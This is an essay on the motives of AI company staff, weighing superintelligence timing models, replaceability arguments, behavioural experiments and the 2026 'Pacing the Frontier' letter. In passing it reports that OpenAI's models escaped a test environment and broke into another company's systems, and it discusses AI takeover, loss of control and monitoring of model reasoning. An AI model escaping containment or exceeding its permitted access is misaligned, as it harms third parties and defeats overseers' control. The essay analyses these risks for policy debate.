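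Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, everyone's death rate will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stay there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy compared with never building it, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

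He then assumes that the risk falls as safety research proceeds, and works out how long to wait. The table shows some of his results. The yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall would reduce a 20% risk to 18% in the first year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
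| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Many of the waits are short because further delay soon becomes unnecessary if progress is fast, and achieves almost nothing if it is slow. The best wait also depends on people's preferences. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. This rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, but if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately.

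The death rate in this model is much too high for judging a short delay. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years but would mean about 200 million deaths next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The harm from a three-year delay depends on people's chance of dying soon, which for most is much lower than their chance of dying decades from now. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile in Bostrom's model only when that risk starts above about 19%. That threshold drops to about 6% with a death rate of 0.75%, and to about 1% with Ruth's 0.2%.

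Jones and Bostrom both find that some people have more reason than others to accept the risk. In Jones's model these are the poor, and Bostrom adds the old and the sick. A healthy, highly paid 30-year-old researcher therefore has less selfish reason to hurry AI development than almost anyone.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the AI system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study.

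### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that the medical and economic benefits do not justify the present risk. He thought that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned how to make superintelligence safer.

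Carlsmith quantified the trade-off the following year in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He assumes that 0.75% of people die each year and that humanity faces a further 0.1% yearly risk of another existential catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

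Nobody knows how much safety research would achieve during a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that works only on safety at first and then develops AI at the pace it would have kept anyway, so every advance arrives late by the same amount, up to a year. Because its computing power keeps growing, the company can keep that pace with a smaller share of it and put more into safety research. In one scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If delay reduced the risk that much, even the seriously ill person should want it, because her chance of dying during one more year is only 10%. But the scenario relies on forecasters' judgements, not measurements, and a year's delay would reduce the risk much less if safety research turned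 out to be unproductive.

Carlsmith's reply works for Ruth, and for most healthy adults, if the risk is near 10% and researchers make even modest progress. It is much weaker for people who are dying and expect progress to be slow, and it weakens as the risk gets smaller because there is less risk to remove. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would keep delaying at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

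He took the job at Anthropic anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He rejects the benefit argument, so it can't be his reason for working there. The only good justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it otherwise.

### Future generations and consent

Ruth's calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later. Extinction would mean none of them are born, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish people should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should.

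One answer is that people who never exist don't lose anything. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not think ethics was only about the interests of existing people, but that it was worth working out what those interests implied.

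A better answer is that delay also endangers future generations, because a war or pandemic might destroy humanity before superintelligence could prevent it. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, however, a three-year delay adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk. Jones found that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves the death rate, since every later generation would also live longer. But that result also compares AI with never having it, and later generations could live just as long if AI arrived three years late.

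The other objection is that most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. A farmer in Kenya can't refuse superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. When a critic raised the patient's wishes in that discussion, Bostrom answered that one can study which choice would serve people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of his paper, but it doesn't give anyone at an AI company the right to choose for everyone.

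Supporters of fast development can also point out that no policy has everyone's consent, since the people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to wait. Governments face the same problem with nuclear power and aviation, and they respond by making companies meet public safety standards. Carlsmith wants something similar for AI. He thinks no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone, and that a company should have to satisfy a neutral third party before going ahead.

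These objections concern whether accepting the risk is right. A researcher who has never considered either could still be motivated by the hope of cures.

### People who would welcome a successor

A few people would not see the loss of human control as a disaster. Besides the man who worried that the "monkeys" would stay in charge, Sun told 80,000 Hours about an influential person who cared more about what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than about what would happen to humans next year. Some people who talk like this believe that a more intelligent species deserves more, and others just find the idea interesting. When her interviewer suggested that they were posturing, Sun accepted that there was some exaggeration.

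Someone who sincerely holds this view might count an AI takeover as one of the benefits, so the calculations above do not apply to them. They would have little reason to support a delay intended to keep humans in control, but they might still support one that made the AIs more likely to be conscious or to have good lives.

### Who should support a coordinated delay

A person who works on AI for its benefits, and who believes it could kill everyone, should want to get those benefits as safely as possible. They should support a delay that all the leading companies join if the reduction in risk would outweigh what people would lose by waiting. They should want the delay to end eventually, because a permanent ban would give up the benefits.

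They could still have good reasons to oppose a particular proposal. Bostrom warns that a pause could push the work into less cooperative countries or secret military programmes, or could let computing power build up so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Someone who agrees with him about timing might also oppose a pause now and support one later. Asking which delay a person would accept is therefore more informative than asking whether they backed the latest petition.

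Some insiders' actions fit this motive. More than 1,000 employees signed the call for tools to slow automated AI development, and, as Gan notes, Amodei has argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and people with other motives might sign it too.

An enforceable agreement to slow down that covered every rival and lowered the value of employees' shares would be a better test of their motives. Some employees who put the chance of extinction at 10% might still want to go at full speed. They may believe that a few more years of research would barely lower the risk, or have a parent in mind who won't live that long. If neither reason applies, the hope of curing disease does not explain why they oppose slowing down.

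## The argument that someone else will build it

Carlsmith sees only one good reason to build superintelligence now, which is that somebody else might otherwise build it. Many of the researchers Sun interviewed gave the same reason. People who use this argument can admit that AI is dangerous, and even that their own company is, because they claim only that the danger would be about as great without them.

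An engineer with a job offer might reason like this:

1. If I turn the job down, the company will hire somebody else.
2. That person will do the work about as well as I would.
3. So the company will build the same systems at about the same time.
4. So my taking the job adds almost nothing to the risk.

Investors argue in much the same way that their money only replaces someone else's.

An engineer who believes someone else will build it anyway still needs another reason to want the job. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an OpenAI researcher who expects the company to destroy the world with or without her, and who decides she might as well have the salary in the meantime. They think some people do reason this way, though they doubt it is the main explanation. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening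 whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Believing that AI was inevitable removed his reason for holding back, but he joined in because he wanted to take part. Carlsmith gives almost exactly this reasoning as his example of a bad version of the argument.

### When the replacement is nearly as good

The marginal effect of a person's support on risk is the risk with that support minus the risk without it. If the difference is positive, the person's support increases the risk.

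Suppose that Omar, an engineer who makes training runs faster, has an offer from a frontier company. His work would bring dangerous systems closer, adding 10 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. He is also careful, and the faults he reports would take away 3 in a million. If he refuses, the company will hire a woman who is 95% as productive, so she adds 9.5 in a million. She is less careful, and takes away only 2. (Nobody has measured such figures.)

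marginal effect = (10 − 3) − (9.5 − 2) = 7 − 7.5 = −0.5

Omar's work adds seven in a million to the risk, but the risk is still half of one in a million lower than if the other engineer took the job. He is slightly more productive, which adds 0.5 in a million, but he is also more careful, which removes 1 in a million. If the other engineer caught faults worth more than 2.5 in a million, Omar would raise the risk by taking the job.

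The table shows what happens when one thing in the example changes. All the risks are in millionths.

| Change to the example | Risk if Omar accepts | Risk if he refuses | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| She is as careful as Omar | 7 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| She is only 80% as productive | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| There is a 10% chance that the company leaves the job empty | 7 | 6.75 | +0.25 |
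| If Omar gets the job, she does the same work for a rival | 14.5 | 7.5 | +7 |

The last change matters far more than the others. Omar has been assuming that the other engineer would do something harmless if Omar took the job. But an engineer good enough for one frontier company is often good enough for another. If the rivals are short of engineers, Omar's acceptance adds a full engineer to the race.

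Hiring also weakens this argument. Companies try to pick the most productive candidate, so someone with an offer is probably more productive than the person who would otherwise get the job. Unless the company also selects for caution, they have no similar reason to think they are more careful. Carlsmith suggests that anyone joining a net-harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. He thinks some people can be exceptions, but that they should allow for bias when deciding whether they are.

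### The company's version

The founders of a frontier company need stronger premises than Omar does:

1. If we stay out, others will build advanced AI about as soon.
2. Those others will be less careful than we would be.
3. If we compete, we have a fair chance of leading, or of getting the others to take more care.
4. Our competing will not speed up the race enough to cancel that out.
5. So we lower the risk by competing.

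Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only the careless companies compete. A careful company enters, with a 30% chance of taking the lead, and if it leads the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall risk falls to 17%:

30% × 10% + 70% × 20% = 17%

But the new company's rivals now have one more competitor to beat. If the extra hurry raises the risk by three percentage points no matter which company leads, the risk is back at 20%. So the case for founding the company depends on whether this effect is smaller than three points, and the founders have a strong incentive to think it is.

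Carlsmith believes that Anthropic lowers the risk on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

The history of the industry gives some reason to doubt the fourth premise. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) OpenAI launched that December. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI, so each company had more rivals to cite as a reason to keep building.

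The email is also good evidence about motive, because Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that fear of China came later, but Altman was already making the same argument about Google.

### George the chemist

The best-known philosophical discussion of replaceability is by Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Williams imagines a man named George who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George's health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will pursue the research with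 more enthusiasm.

Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, so they would tell George to accept. His family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams disagreed, arguing that a person builds his life around certain commitments and has a special responsibility for what he does, rather than for what others do. If George has to give up his opposition to weapons whenever somebody worse is waiting to take his place, other people's plans determine how he lives. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

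Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes justify doing something terrible. In a companion case, captors will kill twenty prisoners unless a man called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. His objection to utilitarians was that they find both cases easy because they ignore whose action it is.

His argument applies only to some AI workers. An engineer who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence is in George's position, but if Omar thinks someone should build it carefully, trying to do so doesn't go against his convictions.

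George would also do some good simply by being a less enthusiastic weapons researcher than the other man. Omar lacks this advantage because a frontier company hires him to be productive, and if he worked slowly on purpose he would have to deceive his colleagues every day.

Even if George accepted the job, we wouldn't know why, because the older chemist has given him an argument for taking it and has also offered him a salary when his family badly needs one.

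### When everyone reasons this way

Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified for 100 jobs, and all of them would accept. Each of the 100 who are hired can truthfully say that the company would have found somebody else, yet together they build the system. If 950 refused, half the jobs would stay empty.

So each engineer's marginal effect can be close to zero while their combined effect is very large. Omar's calculation covers only what happens if he alone changes his mind, and leaves out the combined effect of him and everyone who reasons like him.

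Companies have a similar problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares to the prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some philosophers think the players should cooperate if they reason alike, because each can then expect the other to reach the same decision. On this view, a company that wants everyone to stop racing should stop if its competitors reason the way it does.

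Carlsmith replies that the companies in the race don't all reason alike. The views of some, and of some that might join later, suggest they would continue even if everyone else agreed to stop. Anthropic's decision to stop would not make them stop too, so someone could accept the philosophers' reasoning without concluding that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

Carlsmith's reply works well against people who want one company to set an example. It is less convincing if the reluctant racers make up a large part of the field. If most of the researchers who privately fear AI left at the same time, the remaining companies might be set back by years. They would also lose many of their most careful people, so it isn't obvious that the world would be safer, but the fact that a few determined racers would continue isn't enough to settle the question. The reply also doesn't count against enforcement,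 since a law binds people who would never have held back voluntarily. Carlsmith supports binding restraint, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone.

### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people €10 if they would let healthy mice die. An earlier version by Falk and Szech (2017) gives the details. Of 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone in the group could take €10, and if even one person did, all eight mice would die. This time 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died,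 so the experiment saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

A member of a group could save the mice only if the other seven also refused. Since 41.4% of people refused, the chance of that was about 0.2%:

0.414⁷ ≈ 0.002

The excuse was therefore almost always true. People underestimated how true it was, and about half of them put the chance that their own choice would matter at 10% or more. The more they thought their choice mattered, the less willing they were to take the money. Of the 17 who guessed that nobody else in their group would take it, only one took it. About 18% of those who thought their choice made no difference still refused, much as George did.

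Falk and Szech got a similar result when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The share who kept the money was 39.7% when they decided alone and 58.3% in groups where one selfish person could destroy the whole donation. When groups chose again after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, the selfish share rose by another 12.5 points. Participants expected about as much selfishness from others as did 87 outsiders who were paid to predict the results, which suggests that participants weren't exaggerating it to excuse themselves.

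These numbers help us judge how far to trust the excuse when somebody offers it. In the mouse experiment, about 59 people in 100 took the money in a group and could truthfully say that the mice would have died anyway. About 46 in 100 took it when deciding alone, without that excuse. If the people willing to kill one mouse were also willing to kill eight, then nearly four in five of those who could use the excuse didn't need it. The excuse was decisive for the other fifth, but their motive was still the €10.

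The excuse can be much more powerful in a market. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman had people make trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When any one trader could supply the whole market, so that a person who held back would lose the business to someone else, 83% attempted trades that did large harm for a tiny profit. Only 16% did so when each person could trade a single unit, and 32% did when each could trade three but nobody could replace everyone else. Traders who learned that more of the others were active also traded more, so believing that others would trade affected their behaviour. The belief hardly affected their standards, as they thought the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

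Other experiments suggest that social norms can limit the effect. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. Where no norm existed, they were more willing to act selfishly if another person could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious and concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm having this effect. A norm is not always enough, since the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study disapproved of what they were doing and did it anyway.

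*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested whether people act more selfishly when told that someone else might do the same thing if they don't. It surveyed about 2,400 people in Germany, who chose between cheaper products and ones that caused lower carbon emissions. For some, the choices involved real money and real emission cuts. Everyone outside the control group read that plane and train tickets from Munich to Paris were still available. One group also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, people who read statements like this made more selfish choices, particularly about travel and clothing, and expected other people to be more selfish too.

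Silicon Valley has no settled norm against working for a frontier company, so the excuse probably works well there. People deciding whether to spend years building AI have more than €10 at stake, and more time to think. But the experiments show that someone can sincerely believe the argument, and even be right, without it being their main reason for acting.

### Whether racers would accept limits on everyone

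A person who races only because others are racing should welcome a rule that stops everybody. If a limit is binding and well enforced, rivals can't build the same thing either, and the argument for racing disappears. Someone who still opposes the limit must have another reason. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about researchers who cite China. If those researchers really thought both outcomes would be terrible, one would expect them to at least mention a treaty.

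People who sincerely make this argument can still reject particular proposals to limit AI development. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, has warned that many plans for a pause would give too few people control of AI. But someone with that worry should be able to describe a limit they would accept.

One experiment suggests that people who can say someone else would do the harm anyway don't necessarily want a rule that would remove that excuse. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants bought goods that caused carbon emissions, then voted on whether to put a price on those emissions. Some participants had the market to themselves, while others shared it with a second buyer who could buy in their place. Those who shared the market were no more supportive of the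 price. Their support was five percentage points lower when the revenue would go into the general state budget, and sharing the market made no such difference under the other two uses of the revenue.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The employees wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world had no good way to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

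The signers wanted to be able to have a pause later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, say how much danger would justify slowing down, or back a particular law. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 a few days later, when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. An early copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Hubinger, Nanda, Carlsmith and Marcus Williams.

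Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reproduces an estimate that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The estimate uses LinkedIn headcounts, and the DeepMind figure is probably too high because it includes signers from other parts of Google. Well-known researchers and executives were much more likely to sign than ordinary employees. Musk's xAI was the one large company conspicuously missing, which fits Carlsmith's point that some racers might refuse to join any agreement.

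### How much a signature shows

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic took little risk by signing the letter, since both companies had endorsed it, and a request for research into governance tools was unlikely to lower the value of anyone's shares. About a quarter of the first signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that some people did fear consequences, but anonymity also let them avoid those consequences. Nate Soares complained that the wording was still too soft, and thezvi agreed that it was deliberately vague, arguing that so many important people would not have signed otherwise.

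Suppose that 15% of the employees who race only because others do would sign such a letter, compared with 7.5% of everyone else. These are guesses, chosen to roughly match the overall rate at Anthropic. A signature would then double the odds that an employee is in the first group. Not signing would lower the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.92, because most people in both groups wouldn't sign.

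Earlier letters suggest that company leaders are more willing to sign letters that call for less. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as TIME reported. A separate letter that year called for a pause in training the largest models. Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and he launched xAI within months. A third statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures. The 2026 letter calls for more than the one-sentence statement but much less than the other two.

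The comments people wrote beside their names are often better evidence than the names themselves. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," which he said make catastrophe much more likely. David Clyde, who works on the main stage of model training at OpenAI, said he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Both men volunteered these concerns publicly about the work they are paid to do. Other signers were less worried. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

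Jacob Coxon also signed. Two months later he resigned from Anthropic, which he described as locked in a race. His resignation is much stronger evidence of his motives than his signature is.

### What the companies did about laws

A company gives up more by supporting a binding law than by endorsing a letter. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk said the state should probably pass it, even though he was running a frontier company by then. The governor vetoed it. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed a narrower California law, Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already accepted similar European or federal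 ones.

Anthropic's record is closer to what one would expect from a company that races reluctantly. But neither bill limited how fast anyone could develop AI, and rules about safety plans place little burden on a company that already publishes such plans.

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test new models before release (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. He also said that the break-in by OpenAI's models had forced the company to pause its training, so a company can stop for a while by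 itself despite competition.

OpenAI was less consistent on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that it signed a letter organised by Microsoft urging the government not to restrict them. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so any limit on AI would be much harder to enforce if powerful open models were widespread. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it had never advocated a ban. OpenAI may think open models are safer because outsiders can inspect them, which was one of the letter's arguments. It may also prefer limits it can support in principle but that governments are unlikely to impose soon.

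State lawmakers acted before the new tools were available. In September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such laws let companies support binding rules now, and what a company's lobbyists say about the details is better evidence of its position than what its executives say about a future pause.

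## Influence: changing the company from inside

Researchers who told Sun that superintelligence was inevitable often added that they could at least help make it safer. They hoped for influence, the power to change what a company does. An employee with influence can make a difference even if the company could easily have hired someone else to do the rest of her job.

Influence can come from formal power, such as a vote on the board or the authority to stop a release. It can also come from persuasion, as when a researcher persuades her manager to allow another month of tests. Safety staff can also change what a company does through their own work. If a researcher finds and fixes a fault that nobody else would have found, she makes the model safer for customers without having to persuade anyone. But if the fix would delay the launch by two months, she has to persuade someone with the power to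 delay it.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of this choice. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

Objecting from inside a company works better when the people in charge believe the objector might leave. A manager can safely ignore a researcher who objects to every launch but always stays. But a company can also suffer when leaving is too easy, because the people who care most, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first.

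Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters and could discount their objections as predictable, while the dissenters could feel that they had done their duty.

His theory implies that the argument from influence conflicts with the argument that someone else will build it. If Omar, the engineer with an offer from a frontier company, is easy to replace, his work adds little to the risk, but threatening to resign gives him little influence. If he is hard to replace, his managers will take the threat seriously, but he is also doing work for them that they couldn't have got from anyone else. There are exceptions, because a famous researcher's resignation can embarrass a company that could easily fill her job, and replaceable employees can threaten to leave together.

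People can also influence a company without joining it, by turning down a job there and explaining why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good example and success in hiring push others to improve.

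Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring tactic but warns that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by competing for the lead it pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

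### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

When Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, he published an unusually full defence of taking such a job. He gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing that outcome or playing an important part in it. He thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem, and he had spent much of the previous year writing it up.

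He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he says his decision does not depend on it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A new employee will usually strengthen whatever the company is already doing.
2. Some jobs, however, push in a different direction from the company as a whole.
3. Helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave is one of them, and it suits his skills.
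4. So his work could lower the risk even if Anthropic raises it.
5. Working for a net-harmful company is not always wrong in itself.
6. So he can take the job even if Anthropic turns out to be net-harmful.

Carlsmith supports the fifth step with an intuition. He knows people who work on AI safety inside organisations that he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be net-harmful, and they seem to him right to be there. He feels the same about safety researchers at Anthropic, such as Hubinger. Someone who agrees with Bernard Williams that George should refuse the weapons job may not share this intuition, and Carlsmith does not try to persuade them.

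The third step matters more, and Carlsmith raises the main objection to it. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Writing that an AI must not take over the world is much easier than building one that complies. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight, but replies that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, and that the document may affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. If the objection is right, though, his work has little influence over the danger he fears most.

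His case relies mainly on his own work, and he is cautious about how far anyone can push the company. He lists useful things a frontier company is well placed to do, such as publishing evidence of alarming behaviour by its models, advocating regulation and pauses, and switching its AI systems to alignment research at the right time. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things if they would cripple its business.

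He also considers what he and others might lose by his joining.

| Possible cost | Carlsmith's reply |
|---|---|
| People outside the companies may be better placed to slow AI down | Slowing down buys time, and somebody has to use that time to make AI safe. Companies can also help bring limits about, for instance by sharing evidence of danger |
| Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety | He accepts this as a real cost, because this particular job is better done at Anthropic |
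| He may lose the freedom to speak | He needs approval only for what he writes about his work there, and will have a strong reason to leave if he can't write as he wants to |
| Colleagues may change his mind | He published his main views before joining and will stay in touch with people who disagree, but he won't promise never to move towards his colleagues' views |
| Salary and shares may bias him | He will try to make sure that he could comfortably afford to leave, or to see the shares lose value |
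| His name may make people trust Anthropic too much | He published the statement partly to show how limited his endorsement is |

One reader complained that the statement "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that Carlsmith knew deep down that the job was wrong. The same reader thought Carlsmith could do more good lobbying for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same objections differently.

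Some of the evidence supports his account. He had published his fears about AI well before he took the job, and in 2026, while working at Anthropic, he argued publicly for delaying superintelligence. But his conditions for leaving are mostly about himself. He would leave if he could not write freely, if he found better work, or if he came to think that joining was a mistake. He does not name anything Anthropic might do that would prove he had no influence there, which is the most important condition for someone who joined to have influence. He also joined because he expected to learn a great deal.

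### Paul Christiano and the power to stop a release

Christiano took a position with much more formal power. In September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the foundation, he also attends meetings of the company's own board as a nonvoting observer. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models.

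In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

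The committee and the foundation have powers that no ordinary safety researcher has. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can order safety measures, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

Stopping releases may not be enough. Christiano's main fear is that AI will start to automate AI research, and a company can use a model for that without releasing it. To reduce this risk, the committee would have to control how OpenAI uses models internally. It may have that authority, since the foundation says it governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, but a ban on internal research would meet far more resistance than a delayed launch.

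Critics accused Christiano of lending OpenAI his credibility. Some safety researchers argued that ties to the company had made people in their field less candid, and one said this had happened to him. Some readers suspected that Christiano now wrote more gently than he would have as an outsider, although others found his statement starker than his earlier work. As a government adviser, he must also now stay out of all model evaluations, so the government loses his help with some of the work he knows best.

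Whether his name does more harm than his vote does good depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the committee will face a system it ought to stop within three years. Suppose also that Christiano makes it four percentage points more likely to do so, and that stopping the system would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. His vote then lowers the risk by 200 in a million:

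50% × 4% × 1% = 0.02%

Now suppose that politicians trust OpenAI more because he is there. As a result, a law that would have lowered the risk by half a percentage point becomes five percentage points less likely to pass. That adds 250 in a million:

5% × 0.5% = 0.025%

On these invented figures, he should have refused. If the law became only three percentage points less likely to pass, the added risk would be 150 in a million, and he would be right to accept.

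Christiano says he owns no OpenAI shares, so a possible rise in their price does not explain his decision. A board seat also brings prestige, but he already had plenty. The hope of influence fits his behaviour well, whether or not he gains any.

### What the committee has done since

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

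Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee Christiano had just joined. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can spot misbehaviour. He said he had discussed this work with board members and top executives as he did it, and had understood that senior people supported him. Outsiders can't tell whose account of the firings is right. Either way, if employees no longer know which conversations could cost them their jobs, they will probably speak up less.

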